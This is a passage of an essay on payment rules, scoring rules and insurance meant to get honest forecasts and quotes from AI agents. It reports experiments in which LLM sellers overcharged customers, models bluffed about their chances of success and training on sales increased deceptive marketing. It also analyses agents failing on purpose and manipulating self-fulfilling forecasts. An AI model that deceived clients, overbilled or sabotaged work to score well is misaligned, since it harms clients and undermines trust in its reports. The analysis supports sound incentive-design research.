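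False lists aren't always strategic, however. Applicants can't gain by lying under a fifth mechanism, top trading cycles, in which they exchange their priorities, but Gemini's lists were mostly truthful only 70% to 90% of the time. Under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, many of the lies left the model worse off. The models were also somewhat less truthful when the story was about jobs instead of schools, although the underlying problem was the same.

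The models may have been honest so often because these mechanisms are well known. Hoshino and colleagues found that the models' reasoning named the mechanisms and the best strategy under each, though the prompts had mentioned neither. A client that invents a new payment rule for risk estimates can't assume the agent has read that honest reporting is the best strategy under that rule.

Models are much less honest when they act as expert sellers. A mechanic can do a cheap repair and bill for an expensive one, and a coding agent could charge for safeguards it never added to a migration. Economists call such services credence goods, because the customer often can't judge what was needed even after the work is done.

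In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had four GPT-5.1 sellers compete for four GPT-5.1 customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and the seller always knows which. A thorough treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a basic one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. Sellers post a price for each treatment, but in the unregulated version of the market they can supply the basic treatment and charge for the thorough one.

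In single-round markets, sellers without a stated objective charged an average of 5 for the basic treatment and 8 for the thorough one. At those prices, a seller earns 2 by treating a big problem properly and 6 by cheating. The sellers planned to cheat every time. Other markets kept the same sellers and customers together for 16 rounds. The table shows how often customers with a big problem got the basic treatment in these markets, alongside figures from an earlier experiment with people.

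| Sellers | Customers can't recognize sellers | Customers can recognize sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 99.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1, maximize own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.1, maximize joint payoff | 6.4% | 3.4% |

The sellers had a perfect diagnosis, so none of this was a mistake. Reputation did little to restrain them, because customers mostly looked at the price and kept buying once it was low enough. Sellers solved the problem when a rule required it, but those not instructed to consider the customer still overcharged.

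### Competition and training

*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) found that models debating one another became more aggressive and made more inflated claims when prompted to compete. Without the competitive prompt, they exaggerated only a little. The size of the effect varied widely between models and did not correlate with their general ability.

Training a model on commercial results can make it misrepresent things routinely. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, and in simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the researchers explicitly instructed the models to remain truthful. An operator that trained its agents on the number of jobs they win could likewise get optimistic quotes without asking for false ones.

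### Paying separately for an honest report

One remedy is to cancel whatever an agent gains from its report beyond a reward for accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tested a rule that subtracts the value of being selected from the agent's reward, leaving only the Brier score. The agents again had a table of payoffs but made their own choice. The share of excluded agents that moved above the cut-off fell from 75.3% to 2.1%, and reports differed from the agents' original estimates by an average of 0.7 points.

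The same models exaggerated when doing so increased their reward and mostly stopped when it didn't, which is better evidence that they were acting strategically than the exaggeration alone. In this setting, changing the reward was also enough to get honest reports without retraining the models. However, the models were given a table of payoffs, which made the task easy, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would have worked out the best report without it.

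The honest reports were still poor forecasts. Their Brier score was 0.41, worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by answering 50% every time.

The platform also has to know how much an agent gains from being selected. Zhou and colleagues introduced a 5% error in that value in a simulation where a program always chose the most profitable report. With the separate reward, the platform then matched the selection that honest reports would have produced, with the same agents in the same order, only about 15% of the time. With a version that also charged agents for displacing better rivals, it did so 46.5% of the time. Errors of this size seem likely in practice, because an operator may value a job for reasons that a client can't see, such as the customer's future business.

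### How much of this is role-play?

The prompts in these experiments often push models toward self-interest. Arghal and colleagues told the model that it was "STRATEGIC", said that a strategic agent's report need not be true, and asked it to maximize its payoff. Erlei and Meub told GPT-5.1 to play a participant and not break character, so the prompt presented the task as a game even to sellers given no objective. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which simulates a freelance market, also makes total earnings the agent's goal. A model may treat such prompts as permission to bluff, as a person might lie in poker but not at work.

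Small changes in prompt wording can have large effects. When Arghal and colleagues varied their prompt but kept the same model and payoffs, the bluffing rate on hard tasks ranged from 56% to 86%. It was lowest when the model had to write out the expected payoffs first. One sentence about fairness nearly eliminated undertreatment of big problems among the GPT-5.1 sellers. We would not expect either result if the models had a fixed preference for money.

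This is only partly reassuring for clients, because the operator writes the agent's instructions. An agent told to treat clients fairly may give honest quotes, but one told to maximize earnings may give false ones even if the operator never asked for them. Clients usually can't see which instruction the agent has received. According to Erlei and Meub, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) found in an earlier experiment that human sellers who cared about their customers could outcompete selfish ones by delegating to a model whose objective was visible. When the objective was hidden, customers trusted the model less than they trusted a human seller.

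Some models also stayed honest when lying would have paid more, but not necessarily because they valued honesty. Where theory predicted a bluff on every hard task, gpt-oss-120b bluffed on only 72%. Arghal and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to miscalculation. When the client was certain to accept a high report, the model estimated the chance of acceptance at only 68% on average, and it allowed for damage to its reputation even when a failure wouldn't have caused any. A model that predicted its clients' responses more accurately might therefore lie more. The clearest cases of honesty at a cost are the GPT-5.1 sellers instructed to maximize the joint payoff. They treated nearly all customers properly but lost money on average, because they also set their prices too low.

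The experiments show that payoffs can change an agent's stated confidence when its information stays the same. But the agents were reporting on search results, exam questions and imaginary tasks, and none of the models was among the best of late 2026. Neither experiment on stated confidence included a payoff that clearly favored a low report, so they don't show whether the same agent would also understate its chances when doing so earned more money.

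No published study appears to have varied a price, premium or collateral requirement based on an agent's estimate of its own risk on a multi-step job. We still don't know whether the boat firm's agent would report a 0.5% risk of losing data as 0.25% to halve its operator's premium.

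## What if the agent can change the outcome it predicted?

An agent that quotes for a job usually goes on to do it, so unlike a weather forecaster, it can affect the outcome it predicted. The theory of scoring rules mostly leaves this case out. As *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. In the boat firm's job, both can influence it, because the agent carries out the migration and the firm decides whether it happens.

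### Failing on purpose

Suppose a Brier penalty is the only thing the agent has at stake. If the agent has a 70% chance of success, reports 70% and does its best, its expected score is −0.21. If it reports 0% and submits an empty change, it fails as predicted and scores zero, which is better.

A bonus for success can reverse this. If the client adds a bonus B, an honest agent that tries its best expects

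B × p − p(1 − p).

The slope of this expression is B − 1 + 2p. At p = 0 the slope is B − 1, so the payment rises with p everywhere only if B is at least 1. At B = 1 the expression simplifies to p². With a smaller bonus, the agent still earns more by failing deliberately whenever p is below 1 − B.

The table shows an honest agent's expected payoff under four rules. An agent that fails on purpose and predicts the failure always gets zero, so it gains by sabotaging the job wherever the honest payoff is negative.

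| Chance of success | Brier alone | Brier, bonus 0.5 | Brier, bonus 1 | Logarithmic, bonus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The agent may also be tempted to fail on purpose after it has submitted an honest forecast. Suppose it reported a 30% chance of success and then finds the job easier than expected. Under the Brier score alone, its penalty is now 0.49 if it succeeds and only 0.09 if it fails, so it does better by spoiling the work. With a bonus of B for success, succeeding after a report of r scores B − 1 + 2r more than failing, so a bonus of 1 is again the smallest that removes the temptation at every report.

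RLCR, the training reward of Damani and colleagues, is the Brier score plus a bonus of exactly 1 for success. They prove that the same approach works for any bounded proper rule, provided the bonus is larger than the most that succeeding can lower the score compared with failing. With the logarithmic score, that amount has no limit. An agent that reported a 1% chance of success loses 4.6 if it succeeds and almost nothing if it fails, and at 0.01% it loses 9.2 if it succeeds. No finite bonus is therefore enough for every agent. A bonus of 5 is nearly enough, since deliberate failure then improves an agent's expected score only if its chance of success is below about 1.8%, and a client would rarely hire such an agent. The problem matters more in training, where a model may see many questions it almost never gets right.

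Tan and colleagues extend the analysis to bonuses that vary with the stated confidence. A proper rule is then safe exactly when the reward for success is at least as large as the reward for failure at a stated confidence close to zero. Their asymmetric rule meets this condition without a separate bonus, although, like the logarithmic score, it has an unlimited penalty for false certainty. They also found that models trained on unsafe rewards learned to answer some questions wrongly on purpose, while models trained on safe rewards resisted this. Damani and colleagues had also tried unsafe rewards, but did not produce a clear case of deliberate wrong answers.

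### When trying costs money

The fee and penalty in the boat firm's contract already act as a bonus for success. The operator receives $1.75 on success and pays $2 on failure, a difference of $3.75. If the firm scores a forecast made after the contract is signed, it can weight the Brier score by up to $3.75 without making deliberate failure attractive.

This calculation ignores the $1 in tokens that an agent saves by not trying. Without a score, an attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 27%. A Brier score with a weight of $1 raises that threshold to 33%, and a weight of $3.75 raises it to 52%. The agent with an 80% chance still does the work, but a larger weight makes agents give up on more of the difficult jobs.

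Forecasts of time have the same weakness, since an agent can make a long estimate come true by waiting. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies a manager who forecasts when a task will be done, using information shared by the software worker doing it. Suppose a migration is equally likely to take four or eight hours, and the client charges the worker the squared error of the forecast. A worker who honestly forecasts six hours always pays 4, while one who forecasts eight and stretches a four-hour job to eight pays nothing.

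Bacon and colleagues' solution is to make every extra hour costly enough that finishing early always pays. If no task takes more than ten hours, one rule in their family is

score = time² − 20 × time − (forecast − time)².

The honest worker now averages −84 and the one who stretches the work gets −96.

They also require that the worker and manager can't gain by colluding, which matters for clients that use a separate critic to forecast the agent's success. If one operator collects the payments for both, the critic can predict failure and the agent can deliberately fail. To prevent this, the agent's stake in success has to outweigh the critic's score as well as its own.

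### Forecasts that nobody tests

When a client turns down a job because of a low forecast, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. Suppose the boat firm can either alter its live table or copy everything into a new one, and the agent believes the first method has a 60% chance of success and the second a 10% chance. The firm picks the method with the higher forecast and scores only that forecast.

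Under the Brier score alone, if the agent reports honestly, the firm picks the first method and the agent's average penalty is 0.24. If the agent reports 5% for the first method and an honest 10% for the second, the firm picks the second and the penalty falls to 0.09. The agent lowers its penalty by steering the firm to a method that will probably fail, because that method's outcome is easier to predict. The false 5% adds no penalty, since nobody tries the first method.

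*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) credits this observation to Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no scoring rule makes complete honesty the only best strategy when the forecasts alone determine the client's choice. But a weaker kind of honesty is possible. With a success bonus of 1, the agent expects 0.36 from the first method and 0.01 from the second, so it wants the firm to pick the first and reports that method's chance of success accurately. It still has no reason to be accurate about the second method and could put its chance at 50% without losing anything, which would mislead a firm that wanted to know how good its fallback was. The bonus is essential because, according to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), Othman and Sandholm showed that rules treating success and failure symmetrically can't guarantee even this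 weaker honesty.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues show how to restore the incentive for complete honesty. The client gives every option at least a small chance of being chosen, then divides the agent's score by the chance that the chosen option had. For example, the boat firm might normally send jobs with low forecasts to a programmer but give 5% of them to the agent at random, and multiply the agent's score by 20 on those jobs. The agent's average score is then the same as if the firm tested every forecast, so it can't gain by steering the decision. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who can grade only one question per exam. If every question might be graded, and the less likely ones count for more when graded, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

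Accepting dangerous jobs at random is much less appealing, because it exposes the firm to disasters or the operator to very large penalties. Suppose the agent reports a 50% chance of destroying the firm's data, a $5,000 loss. Letting it do 1% of such jobs would cost the firm an average of $25 per forecast. The firm could cut that to $2.50 by accepting one job in a thousand, but it would then have to multiply the score by 1,000. With a $1 Brier score, an operator whose agent reported a 1% risk and then destroyed the data would owe $980.

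The firm also has to keep its promise. After reading a forecast of 50%, it would rather call the programmer every time, and Chen and colleagues concede that the commitment is "possibly noncredible". If the agent expects the firm to break its promise, it no longer has a reason to forecast rejected jobs carefully.

A more realistic option is to test every forecast on a copy of the database before deciding anything about the live one. *Beyond Self-Resolution* lists such proxy outcomes among the known fixes. But the agent's honest forecast is then its chance of success on the copy, which leaves out problems that occur only on the live system, such as customers making bookings during the change.

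None of this helps if the operator has its own reasons for wanting the job. As Lovén and colleagues note, the client can't reweight a benefit it doesn't pay. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* handles that case by compensating the expert for what it loses when the client chooses something else, but the client has to know how much that is.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids randomizing by using two forecasters and paying each its own score minus the other's. Steering the client toward a predictable option raises both scores, so neither forecaster gains. But this works only if the forecasters can't affect the result in any other way. If one of them also does the job, it can report a 0% chance of success and fail on purpose, earning 0.49 from the score lost by an honest rival that reported 70%.

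### Selling the agent a share of the job

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) consider a client that asks an expert to recommend an action and forecast its result, then follows the recommendation. They show that every payment rule that keeps the recommendation honest amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project.

The Brier score with a bonus of 1 is an example. If a share pays $1 when the migration succeeds, reporting r is the same as buying 2r shares for a total of r² dollars. The price of each additional share rises steadily from zero to $1, so the agent buys until the price equals its chance of success. An agent that puts its chance at 70% buys 1.4 shares for 49 cents, which leaves it 91 cents ahead after a success and 49 cents behind after a failure.

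Such a rule can reward the expert for accurately stating the expected value of the recommended action, but nothing else about it. Rewarding accuracy about any other detail would make the expert favor actions whose results are easy to predict. In one example from the paper, the best action has several equally likely outcomes, while a bad action has one certain outcome. If the best action has four outcomes, a Brier-type score gives an honest expert an average of 0.25 for recommending it and 1 for recommending the bad action.

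For a job that simply succeeds or fails, the client can work out the probability from the expected value, so the client loses no information. The restriction is more serious for an underwriter, who needs much more capital to cover a 0.5% chance of losing $5,000 than a 50% chance of losing $50, although both have an expected loss of $25. If the agent is also choosing how to do the migration, no rule can both keep that choice honest and strictly reward the agent for reporting which of the two risks the firm faces.

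Oesterheld and Conitzer also conclude that experts must not be able to short-sell the shares, because they would then profit if the project went badly. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* that a market on terrorist attacks may encourage someone to commit one, and that a company's internal market on a product launch may encourage staff to sabotage the launch. They identify the proper scoring rules that never reward harmful actions, but find that with n forecasters, these rules may cost the client roughly n times as much as an ordinary rule. For example, if ten contractors all forecast the migration and all have access to the database, any of them could ruin it, so each needs a separate stake in its success.

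### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also change the result without any sabotage, because people react to it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a forecast honest if it is still accurate after everyone has reacted. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Three forecasts are honest in this example, because predicting a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run makes that the actual chance.

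A system that optimizes its Brier score would choose none of them. By the formula in the example, announcing a 100% chance produces a run 94.6% of the time, for an average penalty of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for both the 10% and the 90% forecasts. The system therefore gets its best score by making a run very likely, although it could have published an accurate forecast that kept the risk at 10%.

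The effect can be more ordinary on the boat firm's job. Suppose the firm gives more of its programmer's time to an agent that sounds confident, so that each extra 10 points on the forecast adds 2 points to the true chance of success. Suppose also that a forecast of 70% produces a 70% chance, which makes 70% the honest forecast. Under the Brier score alone, the agent does best by forecasting about 77%, which raises the true chance to only 71%. With the success bonus of 1, its best forecast is 93%, which raises the true chance to about 75%. The bonus that prevents deliberate failure therefore leads the agent to overstate its chances even more.

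Oesterheld and colleagues prove that special scoring rules can make the error as small as the client likes when there are only two outcomes. These rules are impractical because the stakes have to vary enormously with the forecast. A human expert might gain or lose millions of dollars depending on accuracy when the forecast is near two thirds, but only a few cents when it is near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The boat firm's job has three, since it can succeed, fail harmlessly or destroy data. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes simpler rules that remove the incentive to manipulate, but its model has two outcomes and includes audits.

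Developers can also change how they train the model. They can collect the results that followed from its current forecasts, adjust the model to predict those results as if they were fixed, and repeat. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this process settles on an honest forecast, because training never rewards the model for changing the results. That forecast isn't necessarily a good one, since in the bank example the process could settle on either 10% or 90%.

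### Carelessness after buying insurance

An operator can make a forecast wrong by sabotaging the job, but also by no longer taking precautions once it has insurance (moral hazard).

Suppose the operator is liable for the boat firm's data and can pay $5 for a trial run on a copy, which cuts the risk of a $5,000 loss from 0.5% to 0.1%. The trial reduces the expected loss by $20, so an uninsured operator would pay for it. An operator with full cover would save nothing by running the trial, so it would skip it. An underwriter that expects this charges $30, including its 20% loading. If the operator could prove that it would run the trial, the premium would be $6 and it would pay $11 in total, so moral hazard costs the operator $19.

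A deductible gives the operator back some of the loss. It will pay for the trial if

deductible × reduction in risk > cost of the trial.

Here the deductible has to exceed $5 / 0.004, or $1,250. At $1,500, the operator runs the $5 trial, pays a premium of $4.20 and expects to pay another $1.50 through the deductible, for a total of $10.70. The policy would still cover most of the loss in a disaster.

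The deductible works less well when precautions are expensive. A $19 trial would still be worth running, but the operator would run it only if the deductible were above $4,750, which would leave almost no insurance. The operator must also be able to pay the deductible. An operator with only $1,000 would treat a $1,500 deductible as $1,000 and skip even the $5 trial, unless the underwriter held collateral for the full amount.

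A deductible also gives the operator no reason to limit losses above the deductible. If working backups would turn a $50,000 loss into a $5,000 one, an operator with a $1,500 deductible pays the same either way. With 25% coinsurance, where the operator pays a quarter of every dollar lost, the backups would save it $11,250. Xu and colleagues find that coinsurance reduces both moral hazard and expected claims in their model of agent insurance.

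They also point out that moral hazard affects both sides of the contract. A fully insured provider invests less in safety, while an insured user may use the agent for higher-stakes tasks. If the boat firm pays a deductible, it has a reason to keep good backups, but the operator has no reason to run the trial. If the two split an uninsured loss equally, the trial saves them $20 jointly but saves the operator only $10. The operator would then pay for a $5 trial but not a $15 one, even though the $15 trial would save the two more than it costs.

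Both parties would take every worthwhile precaution only if each had to pay the full $5,000, a total of $10,000 for a $5,000 loss. According to *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), the economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in 1982. When effort is hidden and the parties' shares must add up to the whole, there is generally no way to divide the result that gives everyone the right incentive. Either an outsider has to keep the excess, or someone has to monitor the work.

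A deductible also limits the agent's incentive to cause a disaster just to make its forecast come true. Suppose the underwriter scores the agent's forecast of data loss with a Brier weight of $5,000. With a $1,500 deductible, the agent would gain from predicting the loss and then causing it only if it already put the risk above 30%. Without a deductible, it would gain at any risk above zero.

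## Which payment rules reward a truthful quote?

If a client scores an agent's forecast separately from the job, the client has to offset whatever the operator gains by winning the work. Economists have also designed rules that base the payment on both the quotes and the result, so that an honest quote earns the operator at least as much as a false one. In the theory, an agent and its operator are one bidder that knows its own cost and chance of success.

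Such rules are useful only if the bidder knows something the client doesn't. Fradkin and Krishnan argue that this is possible even if there are only a few leading models and anyone can observe them. Their reasons are that an agent also includes its tools, its working environment and information from its operator, and that even a well-known model's chance of succeeding at a particular task is hard to predict.

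### Why an ordinary auction fails

In an ordinary second-price auction for a job, bidders state their costs, and the client hires the lowest bidder and pays it the second-lowest bid. A bidder that overstates its cost can't raise its fee, which depends on a rival's bid, but it can lose a profitable job. Honest bidding is therefore the best strategy, as long as every bidder is certain to succeed.

Now suppose the job is worth $100 to the client if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Agent A would spend $10 on the attempt and has a 90% chance of success. Agent B would spend $5 and has a 70% chance. The auction picks B because B's cost is lower, but A is the better choice. A's attempt is worth $90 on average, which leaves a surplus of $80 after its cost, compared with $65 for B.

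The client could also ask for each agent's chance of success, then pay the winner the stated value of its work minus the surplus its best rival offers. If both agents are honest, A receives $90 − $65 = $25. But A can raise this fee to $35 by claiming a 100% chance, because the fee depends on A's own claim. If A were replaced by agent C, which has the same $10 cost but only a 40% chance of success, C could also collect $35 by claiming 100%. The client would then get an average of $5 instead of the $65 it could have had from B.

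*Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) points out that bidders do best under this rule by claiming they are certain to succeed. Paying a fixed fee only on success doesn't solve the problem, because an agent with low costs still gains by exaggerating its reliability to win the job.

### Paying for the result

Porter and colleagues replace the winner's claim with the actual result. The client still gives the job to the agent with the highest stated surplus. If V is the value of the job and h is the highest surplus among the other bidders, the winner's payment is

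payment on success = V − h

payment on failure = −h.

When A competes against B, h is $65. A wins, receives $35 if it succeeds, and pays the client $65 if it fails. On average it receives 0.9 × $35 − 0.1 × $65 = $25, and after its $10 cost it expects a profit of $15.

In general, a winner with a true chance p and a true cost c expects

p × V − c − h.

The winner's own quote doesn't appear in this formula and only determines whether the agent wins. Winning is profitable exactly when the agent's true surplus is higher than h, which is also when an honest quote would win. If C claims a 90% chance and beats B, its expected profit is 0.4 × $35 − 0.6 × $65 − $10 = −$35.

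The rule in effect sells the job to the winner, much as McCarthy proposed selling a weatherman the business that depends on the weather. A pays $65 for the right to whatever the job produces. The client ends up with $65 whether the job succeeds or fails, so the winner also insures the client. This protects the client from honest mistakes too. If A believes it has a 90% chance of success but really has 70%, its operator loses an average of $5 per job and the client still gets $65.

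Failing on purpose doesn't pay either. Success leaves A $100 better off than failure, and an attempt costs only $10.

The rule is less useful to an underwriter that wants an exact probability. A gets the same contract if it states 99% instead of 90%, since it wins either way. Even if A doesn't know what B will offer, it can state a 95% chance and a $15 cost, which gives the same $80 surplus as the truth. Misstating the surplus is risky for the agent, but the rule gives it no reason to state its cost and chance of success accurately if together they give the right surplus.

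### When the winner can't pay

C's false claim is unprofitable only because C has to pay $65 after a failure. If nobody can make C pay, it receives $35 four times in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average gain of $4 after its $10 cost.

Collateral can restore the incentive. The table shows how good an agent with a $10 cost must be to gain by winning the contract from B, whether or not its quote is honest.

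| Most the client can collect after a failure | Chance of success above which winning pays |
|---|---|
| $0 | 29% |
| $7 | 40% |
| $30 | 62% |
| $65 | 75% |

An agent with this cost should beat B only if its chance of success is above 75%. Collateral of $7 is enough to deter C, but deterring every agent that B should beat requires the full $65.

The client could instead give bidders money up front so that none ends up owing money. If only the winner got this money, every agent would want to win, so the client would have to pay the losers too. Porter and colleagues reject this approach because the payments would be unacceptably high.

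Large penalties also deter cautious operators. After costs, A gains $25 nine times in ten and loses $75 one time in ten. An operator that dislikes this gamble might have its agent understate its chance of success to lose the auction. Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings show in *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation* that the mechanism works if and only if bidders are risk neutral.

The stakes can be much smaller if the client can verify what the attempt cost, for example from a bill for tokens. Porter and colleagues propose that the client reimburse the cost and add a small share of the surplus. In one version, the bonus is a percentage of the difference between the actual surplus and what the client could have expected without that agent. At 1%, A earns 25 cents on success and loses 75 cents on failure, an average gain of 15 cents. C would lose an average of 35 cents by lying.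 The client can deduct the 75 cents from the $10 reimbursement, so the agents don't need to post collateral.

But the client again bears nearly all the risk of failure, and honest reporting is the best strategy only if the other bidders are honest too. The incentive is also weak, because C will lie if winning the job brings it any outside benefit worth more than 35 cents, such as a new customer. An operator that can inflate its token bill has an even simpler way to profit.

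### Contracts without penalties

Many operators may refuse any contract under which they could owe money. The theoretical paper *Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) works out the best a client can do when it can pay only for success and cannot charge for failure. Its model covers contractors in general. Each contractor knows its own cost and chance of success, and can secretly decide not to work after getting the job. The client knows how common each type of contractor is, but not which type it is dealing with.

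A contractor gains by working only if the fee is at least its cost divided by its chance of success. Without a penalty, this ratio is the break-even bid, which is $11.11 for A and $7.14 for B. Bollini and colleagues show that a contractor's incentives depend only on this ratio. An agent with a $1 cost and a 9% chance of success has the same ratio as A and would rank all offers in the same order, although its work creates a surplus of $8 and A's creates $80.

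To get honest reports, the client must therefore hire a contractor with a low ratio at least as often as one with a high ratio. Suppose there is only one contractor, equally likely to be like A or like B. The client would gain more from hiring an A, but favoring A would give a B a reason to pose as one. The client's best policy is to offer $11.11 for success, whichever type the contractor is. It then earns $71.11 on average, compared with $72.50 if it could see the contractor's type and offer the lowest fee that type would accept.

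With several contractors, the best mechanism scores each report by what the client gains from hiring that type, minus the extra fees needed to stop types with lower ratios from posing as it. Where the scores would favor a higher ratio over a lower one, the mechanism averages them. The contractor with the highest score gets the job, unless no score is positive. The client can pay the winner the highest ratio it could have reported and still won. Reporting truthfully is then the best strategy whatever the others report, as in a second-price auction, and this guarantee doesn't reduce the client's average profit.

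Private information can cost the client far more than the $1.39 in this example. With N contractors and K possible types of each, the client can always earn at least 1/(NK) of what it would earn if it could see their types. To guarantee this, it chooses one contractor and one fee in advance, then hires that contractor only if its ratio is no higher than the fee. For five contractors of ten types each, the guarantee is 2%. Bollini and colleagues also construct a case in which the best mechanism would earn at most 16% of what the client would earn if it could see the types. Nearly all the contractors would work for free but almost never succeed, while a few always succeed but have costs of at least half the job's value.

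That case is extreme, and the paper doesn't estimate the loss for real contractors. A client hiring AI agents may also find it hard to know how common each type is, because the mix changes whenever operators adopt new models.

### Several jobs at once

Getting honest quotes can become very expensive when jobs are valuable only in combination. Suppose the boat firm needs both a new database field and a new web form, which are worth $300 together and nothing separately. A different agent can do each job, at no cost and with no risk of failure. Each agent's participation adds the full $300, so the payment rule gives each of them $300, and the firm pays $600 for work worth $300. Porter and colleagues prove that no mechanism can always avoid such losses while also choosing the best agents, making honesty their best strategy and leaving them no worse off on average for taking part.

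Truthful quotes are harder to reward when one agent has to wait for another. In an example from the paper, the second agent owes money if the first one fails, even though the second never got to start. If the second agent suspects the first of exaggerating its chance of success, it can do better by misreporting its own chance to avoid being given the job.

Without penalties, there may not be a best mechanism for several jobs. In an example from Bollini and colleagues, the client has to reward weak contractors for admitting that they are weak, which it can do by giving them a tiny chance of a second job with a huge fee. If the chance is one in 10,000, the fee has to be about 1,500 times what the job is worth. The client can always do slightly better with a smaller chance and a larger fee, so no mechanism is best. The scheme raises the client's profit by less than 1%, and contractors might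 reasonably doubt that the client could pay.

### When agents rate one another

A client may not want to rely on an agent's view of its own reliability. Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2009), in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, describe a supplier that thinks its images are good enough, although its client, a film company, disagrees. In their mechanism, the client asks every bidder to estimate every bidder's chance of success, then combines the estimates, for example by averaging them.

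This gives agents a new way to cheat, by underrating their rivals. Suppose agents A and B have no costs and compete for a job worth $100. A gives itself a 60% chance of success and gives B 100%. B gives itself 60% and gives A 80%. The averages are 70% for A and 80% for B, so B should win. But if A rates B at 0%, B's average drops to 30% and A wins. One natural extension of Porter's rule ignores the winner's ratings when it calculates what the rival could have offered. That leaves only B's 60% rating of itself, so h is $60. A expects to earn $70 − $60 = $10 by lying and nothing by being honest.

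Ramchurn and colleagues remove this incentive by paying the losing bidders, as well as the winner, according to the result. In one of their examples, scaled to a $100 job, each agent receives $40 if the job succeeds and owes $60 if it fails, no matter who does the work, so every agent's expected payment is highest when the most reliable agent wins.

The client pays a lot for this honesty. If the winner has an 80% chance of success, each of the two agents expects $20, so the client pays out $40 of the $80 it expects from the job. On the same terms, ten agents would cost it $200. To attract agents with chances as low as 30%, the client would have to pay each agent $70 on success and charge each agent $30 on failure, which would cost it an average of $100 even with two agents. The client may therefore prefer terms that the weakest agents will refuse.

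The losers also need enough money to pay for someone else's failure. Honesty is the best strategy whatever the others report, but only if each agent believes the others' ratings when it estimates its own prospects. Otherwise, honesty is the best strategy only if the others are honest too. Honest ratings can also share errors, as they did in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment.

### A menu of insurance

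An underwriter can also encourage honest quotes by offering less cover to operators that state a lower risk, to remove the reward for understating it.

Suppose the operator owes the client L dollars if the job fails. By stating a failure probability r, it buys cover of r × L for a premium of L × r²/2. If the true probability is p, its average total cost is

L × r²/2 + p × (L − r × L).

The first term is the premium and the second is the operator's share of the loss. The slope of this expression is L × (r − p), so the cost is lowest when r equals p. For a loss of $1,000 and a true risk of 10%, the costs are:

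| Stated risk | Cover | Premium | Average uncovered loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 | $1.25 | $95 | $96.25 |
| 10% | $100 | $5 | $90 | $95 |
| 20% | $200 | $20 | $80 | $100 |

Each extra dollar of cover costs slightly more than the last. The first is almost free and the hundredth costs about 10 cents, so an operator with a 10% risk buys about $100 of cover. This menu of policies is a Brier score in insurance form, and each policy is one of the score's bets.

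The underwriter loses money on this menu. At a true risk of 10%, it collects $5 and pays out an average of $10, so it needs a fixed fee of at least $5 to break even. But its average loss, L × p²/2, rises to $20 at a risk of 20%. A risk-neutral operator gains exactly what the underwriter loses, so with a $5 fee, only operators whose risk is above 10% would buy, and the underwriter would lose money on all of them. The fee can work if a marketplace requires every operator to buy a policy, or if operators will pay extra for protection. However, operators that want protection also overstate their risk to get more cover. An operator with $2,000 whose utility is the square root of its wealth would do best to state about 13% when its true risk is 10%.

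The menu also provides little insurance. For the boat firm's 0.5% risk of a $5,000 loss, an honest operator gets $25 of cover for about 6 cents and must be able to pay the other $4,975 itself. An operator with few assets has no reason to state its true risk. If it has only $200 and faces a $1,000 loss, it loses everything after a failure unless the policy covers more than $800. Small amounts of cover are worthless to it, so it states a risk of zero.

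On this menu, an operator that states a 10% risk accepts a $900 deductible, while one that states 20% accepts $800. The economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz described a similar pattern in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976). In their model, insurers can't tell safe customers from risky ones. Risky customers buy full cover at a high price per dollar of cover, and safe ones buy partial cover at a low price. The deductible on the cheap policy keeps risky customers from choosing it.

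For example, suppose all operators have $2,000, value money by its square root and face a possible loss of $1,000. Some have a 10% risk of that loss and others 30%. Full cover for the riskier operators costs $300 at a fair price. An insurer can sell the safer operators cover at 10 cents per dollar insured, but only up to about $130 of cover, because the riskier operators would switch to any larger policy at that price. The safer operators would pay $100 for full cover, but are left with a deductible of about $870. Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that if risky customers are rare enough, competition may never settle on a stable set of policies.

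An operator's choice of deductible is better evidence of its risk than a stated probability, because the operator pays if its choice is wrong. But a sincerely overconfident operator will accept a large deductible as readily as an operator whose risk is actually low.

### From the operator to the model

These payments reach the operator and affect the model's quotes only indirectly.

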